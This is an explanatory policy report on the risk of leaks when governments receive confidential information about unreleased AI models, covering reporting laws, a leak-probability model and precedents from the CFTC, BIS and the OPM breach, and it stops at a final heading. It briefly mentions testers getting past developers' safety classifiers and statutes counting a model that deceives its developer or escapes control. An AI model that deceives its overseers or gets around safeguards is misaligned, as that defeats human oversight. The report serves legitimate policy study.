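# Leak and espionage risk when governments hold sensitive information about unreleased AI models

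## What do governments learn about AI models before release?

Companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models usually test them, and often use them for their own work, before releasing them to the public. Officials in several governments now test some models during that period and receive confidential reports about others, because a model that can find flaws in software or help someone make a biological weapon may do harm from the day it is released. Developers and some of their allies object that every agency holding such information is another place where a spy, competitor or criminal could steal it. How serious that objection is depends first on what information the agencies hold, which varies widely.

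Pre-release information is anything about an unreleased model that its developer has not made public, from a planned launch date to the model itself. A custodian is any company, agency or contractor that holds or can access this information. The developer is the first custodian, but there may be others before a government becomes involved. For example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). Much pre-release information is also a trade secret, meaning that it is commercially valuable and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

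### From weights to release dates

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor what they do or cut off their access.

Access to a running model gives away less, because the tester sends questions and reads the answers while the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. Testers still learn what the model can do, and someone who collected enough answers could use them to train another model. Government testers also get access that ordinary customers will not. Developers frequently give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, versions of their models that lack some or all of the usual refusals and filters, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement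 by CAISI's parent institute, NIST.

Everything else governments learn comes in documents. Results of dangerous-capability tests record how far a model can help with, say, a cyberattack or a pathogen. Details of safeguards and security describe the filters that catch misuse and the defences around the weights. Training methods show how the developer makes the model, and computing budgets show how much processing power it is putting into each project. Incident reports describe what went wrong with a model. The documents also include release dates.

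Rivals, foreign intelligence services and criminals want different things from this list, and the items go stale at very different speeds.

| Information | What a rival company gains | What a foreign intelligence service gains | What a criminal gains | How long it keeps its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The finished product, without the cost of training it | The same model for its own use, free of the developer's monitoring | A model whose refusals they can strip out | Until a freely downloadable model does as well |
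| Access to a running model | An early look at its strengths, and answers to train on | A head start in finding software flaws before defenders do | Help with attacks, above all from a reduced-safeguard version | Until release for an ordinary version; longer for a reduced-safeguard one |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | A score to beat | A guide to which models are worth stealing | Hints about which tasks the model can help with | Months for scores; indefinitely for answers that contain weapons knowledge |
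| Details of safeguards and security | Some engineering ideas | A plan of the defences around the weights | Ways past the filters | Until the developer changes them, which may be long after release |
| Training methods | A cheaper route to the same capability | The same, for companies at home | Next to nothing | Months to years, until others find or publish the method |
| Computing budgets | The developer's research strategy, and early notice of a new training run | A measure of its own country's lead or lag | Next to nothing | Until the resulting model appears |
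| Incident reports | Ammunition against a competitor | A failure it may be able to reproduce | The same | Until the developer fixes the flaw |
| Release dates | A chance to launch first | A deadline for theft or preparation | A tip for trading in shares | Until the announcement |

These shelf lives are judgments, not measurements. For weights, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), written for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), comes close to providing a rule. A developer must protect a model against theft until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them, but the duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. On that reasoning, stolen weights lose most of their value once a freely downloadable model is as capable.

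Strategic information loses its sensitivity sooner. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer that discloses how it divides its computing power may alert competitors to a new training run well before the model comes out, and they propose reporting such figures in summarised form. If the family an internal model belongs to is secret, they suggest disclosing it to auditors and regulators first and to the public after a short delay, as OpenAI has done in earlier model documentation.

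Release does not make information about safeguards harmless. Anyone can then use the model with the same filters in place, so a description of the filters' weak points may be worth more to a criminal after launch than before it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves in general, from safeguards that catch particular violations. A description of how a developer trains its model to follow written principles will generally not reveal a specific weakness, but a description of how a monitoring system is set up could.

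The commercial value of information is therefore a poor guide to its danger. After the weights themselves, a competitor would probably most like to have the training methods, which are of almost no use to a criminal. If an agency leaked them, the company could lose its lead without anyone being endangered. A working trick for getting past a filter could help a terrorist but is of almost no use to a competitor, so leaking it might do the company little commercial harm.

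### The channels open in December 2026

Six channels matter most for the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom.

- CAISI tests models under agreements with developers. NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that remained unreleased.
- Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give federal agencies early access to a covered frontier model, meaning one that the National Security Agency (NSA) designates because of its advanced cyber capabilities. The scheme is voluntary, and the administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, as Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reported.
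- Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), developers send a state office incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from their own use of their models.
- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).
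- Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice send the European Commission's AI Office a long report on each model by the time they put it on the market. Signing is optional, but the EU's AI Act binds them either way.
- The UK AI Security Institute tests models and their safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave both the institute and CAISI non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and government testers found ways around them that the companies then used to strengthen them, Charnock and colleagues report.

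Britain may add legal duties to these arrangements. In early 2025, the government repeated its plan to place binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most powerful systems, in the technology department's (DSIT) *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*. Illinois, like California and New York, has enacted a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The Illinois law takes effect in 2027.

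Most of these channels give governments reports or access to models rather than weights. The reporting duties in SB 53, RAISE and the Code call for documents. Executive Order 14409 provides for access to models, which a developer can give while keeping the weights on its own servers. The most likely exception is testing in classified environments, which the CAISI agreements allow. A classified network may have no connection to the developer's machines, in which case someone would have to copy the model onto it. NIST does not say how the testers handle this.

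### What developers must report

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) confirms that SB 53 and RAISE cover the same companies. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones must file internal-use summaries, which are confidential periodic reports on catastrophic risk from a developer's own use of its models.

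The terms come from the Code, the enacted text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the amended New York bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Voluntary; the AI Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025 |
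| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office; for incidents, national authorities too where applicable |
| Internal use | Summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The same, but the office must agree to any other schedule | Part of the Model Report, due by market launch; for a developer's most capable models, an update at least every six months, with some exceptions |
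| Incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred | First report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm; updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same | No separate deadline |

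An internal-use summary could be how an official first learns of a model that the public does not know exists. It may still contain few secrets, because the two states receive only a summary of the developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk. Both statutes define that risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

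According to Charnock and colleagues, neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies which facts about internal use a developer must disclose. They would prioritise four: which worrying behaviours the developer watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. New York could specify the required disclosures by regulation, since the amended act gives the Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

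The EU's Model Report is much more detailed. It includes a high-level account of the model's architecture, training method and data, and describes how the developer has used the model, including to build, oversee or evaluate other models. It lists the safeguards and their limitations, and every security measure that protects the weights. For each relevant test, the developer supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so the AI Office may hold some of the model's dangerous answers. Developers may remove trade secrets from the versions they publish, but the AI Office gets the full text except where national security law requires redactions.

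The Model Report contains sensitive information about a developer's plans, even though much of what it says about the model itself is no longer pre-release information when it is submitted. The report is due when the model goes on the market, and a developer acting in good faith may send an interim version then and the rest up to 15 business days later. The developer must also outline the techniques and assets it intends to use to improve the model over the next six months, and how later models may differ in capability. The Code's example is a summary of a new architecture that makes computing markedly more efficient. A competitor would have the most reason to steal this part of the report. It contains only summaries, though, and the developer keeps the detailed description of the architecture unless the AI Office asks for it. According to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview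 of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce such requests, and to demand access to models, began on 2 August 2026.

Incident reports differ just as much in detail. California and New York require the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Under the Code, even the first report covers the chain of events, the harm and the developer's response. Later reports add a root-cause analysis, including the inputs that produced the failure and any safeguard that someone bypassed. Until the developer fixes the flaw, this analysis is close to instructions for reproducing the failure.

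Under both state laws, unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. (Catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk count separately.) A spy who copied the weights and did nothing further with them would not trigger a report under either law. The Code's five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. So officials in Brussels could learn of a theft that a Californian company had no duty under SB 53 to report in Sacramento.

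SB 53's incident deadlines were unchanged in the codified text that the legal database Counsel Stack held in May 2026. Pressure since then has been for stricter rules. In August, OpenAI asked for amendments that would expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), and on 18 November the state released its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). New regulations may widen what California collects, but the governor's order does not change the deadlines, which the legislature set.

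New York has yet to receive its first mandatory summary. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. In mid-November, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date. Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the new office that will run the system only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

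Both states exempt these reports from their public-records laws, but officials may share some of them with other parts of government. New York's office can choose to pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's equivalent clause lets officials forward incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not list internal-use summaries.

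## How could telling an agency make a leak more likely?

A developer that sends a report to an agency keeps the original, so a thief can steal the information from either one. Disclosure will therefore usually make a leak at least slightly more likely, unless officials use what they learn to push the developer to guard its secrets better. The trade-secret objection rests mainly on this point, which is hard to dispute.

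A leak is also permanent. No court can make rivals forget a training method once they know it, and information that becomes public is no longer a trade secret. The company also cannot choose which agency holds its information. It can inspect a cloud provider's security before signing a contract, and leave if the provider becomes careless, but it cannot leave a regulator. If the agency loses the information, the company suffers most of the commercial damage, while the officials who decided how much to collect suffer little.

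### What an agency adds to the risk

Security specialists use the term attack surface for all the systems, people and connections through which someone could steal information. Telling an agency can enlarge the attack surface in five ways.

Most obviously, telling an agency creates extra copies of the information, usually more than one. A report that a company sends by email ends up on two mail servers, in their backups, and on the laptop of anyone who opens the attachment. An agency that promises to delete the report has to find all of these copies.

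Telling an agency also increases the number of people who could leak the information. Every official or contractor who reads the report could become an insider, meaning a person with authorised access who leaks, steals or misuses what they can see. Some of this risk remains even if the agency keeps no copy, because an official who reads a document at the company's office will remember part of it and may later work for a competitor.

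Telling an agency adds some risk even if the agency has excellent security, because the information can now leak from two places and the company's own copy is no safer than before. Critics tend to stress that the agency may also guard the information less well than the company does.

If every leading developer reports to the same office, a spy needs to break into only that office instead of each company. The combined information may also be worth more than the separate reports, because a reader can compare the companies to see which is ahead and which methods several of them arrived at independently.

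Finally, testing may require a new connection into the company's network. Government testers need accounts or keys to query a model that runs on the developer's machines. Someone who stole those credentials could also query the model, and might reach one of the versions with reduced safeguards that developers give to CAISI. If the developer had not properly separated the test system from the rest of its network, the intruder might reach other systems too.

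Few arrangements involve all five. California's Office of Emergency Services receives documents, so it adds copies and readers and keeps several companies' reports together, but it doesn't need a connection to any of the companies. A CAISI tester who queries a model over the internet needs a connection but not a copy of the weights. A safeguard that removes one of these risks may leave the others unchanged.

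### How much does another custodian add?

Suppose that custodian *i* has a probability *p_i* of leaking the information within a year. The probability that it does not leak is 1 − *p_i*. If the custodians are independent, so that a leak at one makes a leak at another neither more nor less likely, the probability that none of them leaks is the product of these terms. The probability of at least one leak is therefore

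1 − ∏(1 − *p_i*)

where ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all the custodians.

Suppose a company has a 10% chance of a leak each year and an agency has a 5% chance. The chance that neither leaks is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the chance of at least one leak is 14.5%. This is slightly less than 15% because both would leak in one year out of 200. If the agency holds the material for only a month, its chance of a leak falls to about 0.43%, and the chance of at least one leak over the year is 1 − (0.90 × 0.9957), or about 10.4%.

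None of the percentages in this table is an estimate for a real company or agency.

| Illustrative case | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| Company at 10%, telling nobody | 10% |
| The same company, and one agency at 5% for a month | About 10.4% |
| The same company, and one agency at 5% all year | 14.5% |
| The same company, and four agencies at 5% all year | About 27% |
| Company at 1%, and one agency at 5% all year | About 6% |
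| Company at 40%, and one agency at 5% all year | 43% |

In the last two rows, the company that leaks less has the more credible objection to reporting. It almost never leaks, so reporting to a mediocre agency makes a leak six times as likely. The same agency adds only three percentage points to the risk of a company that already leaks in two years out of five, and that company would reduce its risk far more by fixing its own security than by not reporting.

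The formula is wrong in several situations that matter for AI, including when breaches are linked. If the company and the agency use the same email software, one flaw may let an intruder into both. If each one's individual risk stays the same, this overlap makes the formula overstate the total risk. For example, if the agency leaked only in years when the company also leaked, the total would stay at 10%. The formula understates the risk when a breach at the agency helps someone attack the company. Suppose the agency holds a description of the defences around the model weights, and the company's own risk rises from 10% to 30% in any year when a thief reads it. If thieves get into the agency in 5% of years, the company's average risk of losing the weights rises to 11%, even though the agency never held them.

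The formula does not account for pooling many companies' secrets in one agency. Suppose that five rivals, each with a 10% risk, report to one agency with a 5% risk. The formula gives 14.5% for each of them, as if it were the only company reporting. But the chance that all five lose their secrets in the same year rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 20. A leak that exposes all five may do less harm to competition among them than a leak that exposes only one, but it is the worst case for a government worried about foreign espionage. A richer collection may also attract more capable thieves, in which case the agency's 5% risk would rise as more companies reported.

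The formula also treats all leaks as equal. Suppose that losing everything the company holds would cost 100 units, and that losing the short summary in the agency's files would cost 1. The chance of at least one leak is still 14.5%, but the expected loss rises by only half a percent, from 10 units to about 10.05. The probability of a leak can therefore rise a lot while the expected harm barely changes. The expected harm could rise much more if the agency's few pages describe the defences.

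The figure for one month is also optimistic, because it holds only if a thief is equally likely to arrive at any time and leaves immediately. An intruder who has been inside the agency's network since last year can copy a document the day it arrives, so deleting it four weeks later doesn't prevent the theft. Early deletion is still useful because it limits how many older documents an intruder can take.

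### The regulator that wanted traders' source code

The closest precedent comes from finance. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US markets in futures, contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. By the 2010s, computers did most of this trading, and it sometimes went wrong. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the prices of many US shares and stock-index futures fell and recovered extraordinarily fast. Two years later, a coding error cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Commissioner Rostin Behnam recounts both episodes in a statement attached to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020).

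In December 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It would have required controls to stop faulty orders before they reached the market, and would have made some automated trading firms register with the agency, keep the source code of their trading programs, and show it to officials. Source code is the written instructions that make up a program. Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Flash crash fears subvert trade secret protection of source code* (2016) explains that this code is usually the most valuable asset and most closely guarded trade secret of a firm that trades by computer. The nearest equivalent at an AI company would be the weights and training methods together.

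The CFTC could already get the code with a subpoena, a legal demand that the recipient can challenge. Under the proposal it would have treated source code as ordinary "books and records", which both its staff and the Justice Department could see on request. *What's the big deal about source code?* (2016), from the Futures Industry Association, a trade body, sets out the case against this and reports on a hearing in the House of Representatives that July. Richard Gorelick, who sat on the executive committee of the association's group for trading firms, told the lawmakers that the code contained trade secrets that were expensive to develop and that the regulator would learn little from it. He compared reading the code to taking a car apart to predict traffic, which would help someone who wants to build a car but reveal nothing about congestion.

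That comparison shows that the leak formula leaves out what the agency gets in return for the added risk. If Gorelick was right, even a very small risk would have been too much. The argument applies only partly to AI, because a regulator that wants to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon would learn a great deal from test results but little from the training code.

The loudest critic inside the agency was J. Christopher Giancarlo, then one of its three sitting commissioners. In June 2016, he made two arguments under separate headings in *Opening Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo before the CFTC Staff Roundtable* (Giancarlo, 2016). The first was that due process requires the government not to take private property unless the owner can contest the demand. The second was about security. Hackers had recently broken into the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation,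 the Internal Revenue Service and the Federal Reserve, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, had lost 21.5 million personnel records, including Giancarlo's own.

A footnote to the June statement quoted the *Financial Times* on the CFTC's own record. In 2011 Senator Bernie Sanders released confidential CFTC data that identified traders with large oil and gas positions, and in 2012 the exchange operator CME alleged that papers by CFTC economists had revealed individual customers' positions. The newspaper also warned that an official who had inspected a firm's code might go to work for a rival. The risk in these examples comes from how many people see a secret and what they do with it, not from hacking, so better network security would not have helped.

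### What the CFTC offered, and what Giancarlo wanted

On 4 November 2016 the Commission voted 2–1 for a revised proposal. Instead of requesting source code on their own authority, staff would need a subpoena or a "special call", a demand for information from the agency's market oversight division, and the commissioners would have to vote to approve each one. The revised text also cited section 8(a) of the Commodity Exchange Act, which forbids the agency to release trade secrets. The proposal would also cover far fewer firms. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) put the number at about 120, whereas some commenters had expected the original version to require thousands to register.

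These changes addressed the security objection only indirectly. A vote for each request would have made copies rarer, and the pool of firms was smaller, at 120 rather than thousands. But none of the changes would have made a copy harder to steal once the agency had it. The legal ban on officials releasing trade secrets already existed, and it does not stop outsiders from stealing them.

*Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (Giancarlo, 2016) argued that if the CFTC meant to protect the code, it should write specific protections into the rule. It suggested reading the code only at the owner's premises or on computers with no internet connection, and returning all of it after the review. It also predicted that holding the code would make the CFTC a target for a wider group of criminals, including commercial spies. In the formula, the agency's *p* would rise because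 of what it had collected.

Giancarlo's dissent added examples to those from June. A week earlier, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had disclosed that an employee copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives before retiring and could not find the drives when the agency asked for them back. The same day, an attack had knocked out the CFTC's servers. Giancarlo also cited a ranking that placed federal, state and local government last in cybersecurity, behind 17 private industries.

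This evidence shows that agencies lose data, so *p* is above zero. It is weaker support for the claim that the CFTC would have been a worse custodian than the trading firms. The ranking is an average over every kind of government body and does not measure the CFTC specifically. The attack on the CFTC's servers was a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with traffic until it stops responding and does not in itself steal anything. The victims listed in the June statement also included some of the country's most prestigious law firms, which are private custodians that companies choose for themselves.

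Giancarlo also worried that if the CFTC could demand source code, other American regulators and foreign governments would want the same power. China had already tried to obtain the code of US technology companies, and the US government had opposed it. Each additional agency holding the code would be another place it could leak from. With the illustrative figures used above, a company reporting to ten agencies at 5% each would face a 46% chance of a leak somewhere. Giancarlo's prediction about source code can't be checked, because the CFTC never adopted the rule, but AI reporting requirements, which are much milder, have spread from one American state to another within about a year.

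### Which argument won?

The industry still objected to the revised version. FIA (2016) called access to source code without a subpoena the proposal's most contentious issue, and questioned replacing the subpoena with a special call. Giancarlo became head of the agency in January 2017, and the proposal went no further. In June 2020, under Chairman Heath Tarbert, the Commission voted three to two to withdraw it. The Commission also ruled out any future proposal that would make market participants hand over source code and other intellectual property without a subpoena.

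The Commission gave only general reasons for the withdrawal, citing feedback from commenters and further consideration, so the withdrawal does not show that fear of leaks defeated the disclosure rule, though opponents of AI reporting could cite it that way. Commenters had objected to the registration requirement, the cost and the rigid risk controls as well as to the source-code provision. Four commissioners attached statements. Tarbert called access without a subpoena the most problematic part, and Brian Quintenz thought it probably unconstitutional. Dan Berkovitz, who voted against the withdrawal, conceded that parts of the proposal may have been "a bridge too far". None of the four mentioned hacking, leaks or how the agency would have stored the code.

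The two arguments call for different remedies. A subpoena should satisfy someone concerned about due process, because the owner can contest how much code the agency takes, when and how, but it should not satisfy someone concerned about theft, because code obtained by subpoena is as easy to steal as code obtained by special call. Subpoenas might not even have produced fewer copies, since, as Giancarlo pointed out, both routes required a vote of the commissioners. The Commission kept the subpoena and adopted none of the storage rules that the dissent had proposed. This fits the due-process argument better, but security may still have influenced some of the votes.

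The distinction matters for AI because the due-process argument has much less force there. Developers that let CAISI test their models have agreed to it, and the reports that California and New York require were specified by legislators in statute. Giancarlo had also wanted legislators to decide, saying that Congress, not an unelected agency, should determine whether the government could take valuable private property without a legal proceeding. An AI developer that invokes Regulation AT against these arrangements is left mainly with the security argument, on which the CFTC never ruled.

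### The 2024 proposal for AI developers

AI companies had an early chance to raise the objection themselves. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies building the most powerful models. The department sent some of them a compulsory survey in January 2024. That September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is best known for export controls, proposed making the reporting regular. It announced the proposal in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

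The text, in the Federal Register (2024), covered any company that planned within six months to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and any that acquired a very large computing cluster. BIS thought at most 15 companies qualified. Each would email the bureau its plans every quarter. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover its training activities, who owned and possessed the model weights, the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and the physical and digital security around the training and the weights.

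This design was risky when judged by the five parts of the objection. It would have put the plans of every leading American developer, including early notice of new training runs, in one inbox. The answers to the follow-up questions would have been even more sensitive. They would have described how up to 15 companies protected their weights, so a breach at the agency would have made a breach at a company more likely. The design avoided only one risk, that of creating a new connection, because officials would have received answers and not access to models.

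BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. It promised to treat all submissions as confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which prohibits publication or disclosure unless the president decides that withholding the information would be contrary to the national defence. Like the CFTC's reference to section 8(a), this legal promise bound officials but did nothing to stop an intruder. The proposal gave few technical details beyond the email address for the quarterly notices. BIS would have told companies how to submit their detailed answers in later instructions.

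### Who raised security?

Comments were due by 11 October 2024, and both sides brought up storage.

SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, was the most specific of the trade associations. It cited recent breaches of government-held information but did not name any. It considered email the wrong way to send sensitive facts about AI models, and said that the common precaution of encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email fails because anyone who gets into the inbox has both. It asked BIS to keep the material in an isolated environment, tightly control who could enter and what could leave, and collect only what served the stated purpose of national defence.

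CCIA (2024), which represents computer, internet and telecommunications companies, made similar requests. It wanted the rule itself to spell out the security protocols, much as Giancarlo had in 2016. It also wanted an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for confidentiality, secure storage and the same exemption in one short paragraph. Most of its letter was about the work of preparing the reports, which it thought BIS had underestimated.

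These three groups wanted to report once or twice a year instead of every quarter, and they wanted better protection for what they sent. None of them asked BIS to abandon the rule because the information might leak. Fewer reports would have meant fewer messages to intercept, but would have done little to reduce the risk of theft from storage if BIS kept every report. An agency can reduce that risk by asking for less information or deleting it sooner.

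Supporters of the rule were just as worried about the security of information emailed to BIS. The evaluator METR called the proposal valuable, and its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) recommended that BIS publish an encryption key so that companies could send emails only authorised staff could read. Encryption would stop someone who intercepted an email from reading it, but not someone who tricked an official into giving up a password, so METR also asked for strict access controls and automatic defences against phishing. It also wanted guidelines on how BIS could share the information inside and outside the agency. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), which also backed the rule, suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform.

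The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, went furthest in spelling out the danger while asking for more disclosure. MIRI (2024) expected that outsiders, possibly with the resources of a state, might try to get at the information. It proposed sorting it into three tiers:

- The highest would hold "algorithmic secrets", such as a method that lets models learn much faster, and probably also the location of model weights and the details of cybersecurity measures. BIS should guard these like weapons designs.
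- The middle tier would hold material such as the results of dangerous-capability tests, which BIS could pass to particular agencies or trusted partners but not publish.
- The lowest would hold general information that would do little harm if it got out.

This directly addresses the problem of unequal sensitivity, because it gives the most protection to the few documents that would do the most damage. It also shows how much information a single reporting channel can contain. MIRI insisted, however, that sensitivity did not excuse insufficient reporting. It wanted BIS to ask about new training techniques, internal forecasts of what future models could do, and recent security incidents. It also pointed out that a leak of what BIS knew about data-centre security would be a serious liability for the data centres.

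The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, also wanted companies to report more. Its submission, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), called for them to hand over all the raw data from their tests, including the inputs and outputs, because averages can hide a rare but catastrophic result. The reasoning is sound, but if BIS had agreed, its files might have held some of the models' dangerous answers as well as their scores, and the case for METR's access controls would have been much stronger.

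Not every critic of the rule mentioned leaks. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* criticized the use of computing power to measure risk and the burden on open-source projects, but did not discuss how the reported information would be stored.

Software companies and researchers who fear a catastrophe have opposite views of AI regulation, but both told BIS that email was not good enough and that it should control access strictly. They disagreed about how much BIS should collect. The trade groups cited the danger of a leak as a reason to ask for less, while MIRI concluded that BIS should ask for a lot and protect it properly.

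BIS never had to choose, because it had not issued a final rule by 20 January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The revocation removed the instruction that the rule was meant to carry out but left in place the Defense Production Act powers BIS had relied on. It was part of a broader rejection of Biden's AI policy and had nothing to do with how BIS would have stored its reports.

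## What did the 2015 OPM breach show?

The Office of Personnel Management, whose breach Giancarlo cited in arguing against the CFTC, kept records on federal employees and ran background checks for security clearances. In 2014 and early 2015, intruders copied its background-check files on 21.5 million people. Many of the files contained what applicants had disclosed about their mental health, drug use or gambling debts.

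The fullest public account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report that the committee's Republican staff wrote after a year-long investigation. The committee's senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, refused to support it, mainly because he thought it assigned blame unfairly and included too little about contractors.

### Two intruders, one of them unnoticed

According to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), malware found in 2015 showed that someone had got into OPM's network by July 2012. OPM learned of the problem only on 20 March 2014, when US-CERT, the federal team that responds to cyberattacks, warned it that data was leaving the network. The two organisations decided to watch the intruder to gather intelligence before acting (Krebs on Security, 2016).

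The committee calls this intruder Hacker X1. While OPM watched, X1 copied manuals and other technical documents about the systems that held the background files. A witness who had worked on the response told the committee that an attacker would learn from these documents how the systems fitted together, and that they might contain account names and network addresses.

On 7 May 2014, a second intruder, Hacker X2, logged in by posing as an employee of KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background checks for OPM. X2 installed malware and created a backdoor, a hidden way to return. OPM did not notice because of gaps in its security. It was still watching X1, who was getting close to the background files and had put software that records keystrokes on the computers of several database administrators. On 27 May, OPM carried out a plan it called the "Big Bang" and expelled X1, but X2 remained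 in the network.

In June, X2 reached the servers that supported background checks. The thefts began the next month.

| What the intruders took | How much | When | Time until OPM noticed the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background-check files | 21.5 million people | July and August 2014 | About 8 months |
| Personnel records | 4.2 million current and former employees | December 2014 | About 4 months |
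| Fingerprints | 5.6 million people, who also had background files | About 26 March 2015 | About 3 weeks |

OPM stored the personnel records in a data centre belonging to another department, Interior, and X2 reached them through OPM's own network.

On 15 April 2015, a contractor on OPM's security team spotted suspicious traffic to opmsecurity.org, a web address registered under the name of Steve Rogers, the fictional Captain America. By then X2 had been inside OPM's network for more than eleven months. OPM told the public about the theft of personnel records on 4 June and of background files on 9 July, almost a year after the theft of the background files began.

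The public had heard about X1 much earlier. In July 2014, after press reports, OPM admitted that someone had taken material from its network. It said no personal information was involved, but did not mention that the documents described the background-check systems.

### Why the thefts succeeded

X2 needed very little to get into OPM's network. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that 99% of users could log in with only a password at the time, although federal agencies had long been told to require a second proof of identity, such as an ID card. The committee concluded that OPM could have significantly delayed or limited the theft if it had fully enforced that rule when it first learned that hackers were after the background files.

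OPM also kept poor records of activity on its network. It began logging traffic in and out of the main background-check system only in March 2014, after X1 had stolen the manuals. Investigators could not tell what the intruders had accessed in the first 17 months or so after the first known entry, so the true losses may exceed the published numbers.

OPM's inspector general, who audits the agency independently of its management, had repeatedly recommended improvements before the breach, but the House Oversight Committee found that the agency's leaders had not heeded them. The committee traced the agency's management problems to 2005. It also published the security budgets of 24 agencies. OPM's was the smallest in fiscal 2015, at $7 million, while the Commerce Department spent $194 million.

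The amount of old material made the breach much worse. The committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, said it would affect people who had applied for federal jobs as far back as the mid-1980s, including some who were never hired (Dark Reading's *OPM Breach Two Waves of Attacks Likely Connected, Congressional Probe Concludes*). Better passwords might have kept X2 out, but only deleting or separating the old files would have limited what an intruder could take once inside.

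Cummings thought the most important finding was how far federal security depended on contractors, and he considered the security requirements for them inadequate. The Republicans put more of the blame on OPM's managers. Both explanations fit the events, because X2 used a contractor's login and OPM had required nothing more than a login.

### Was it China?

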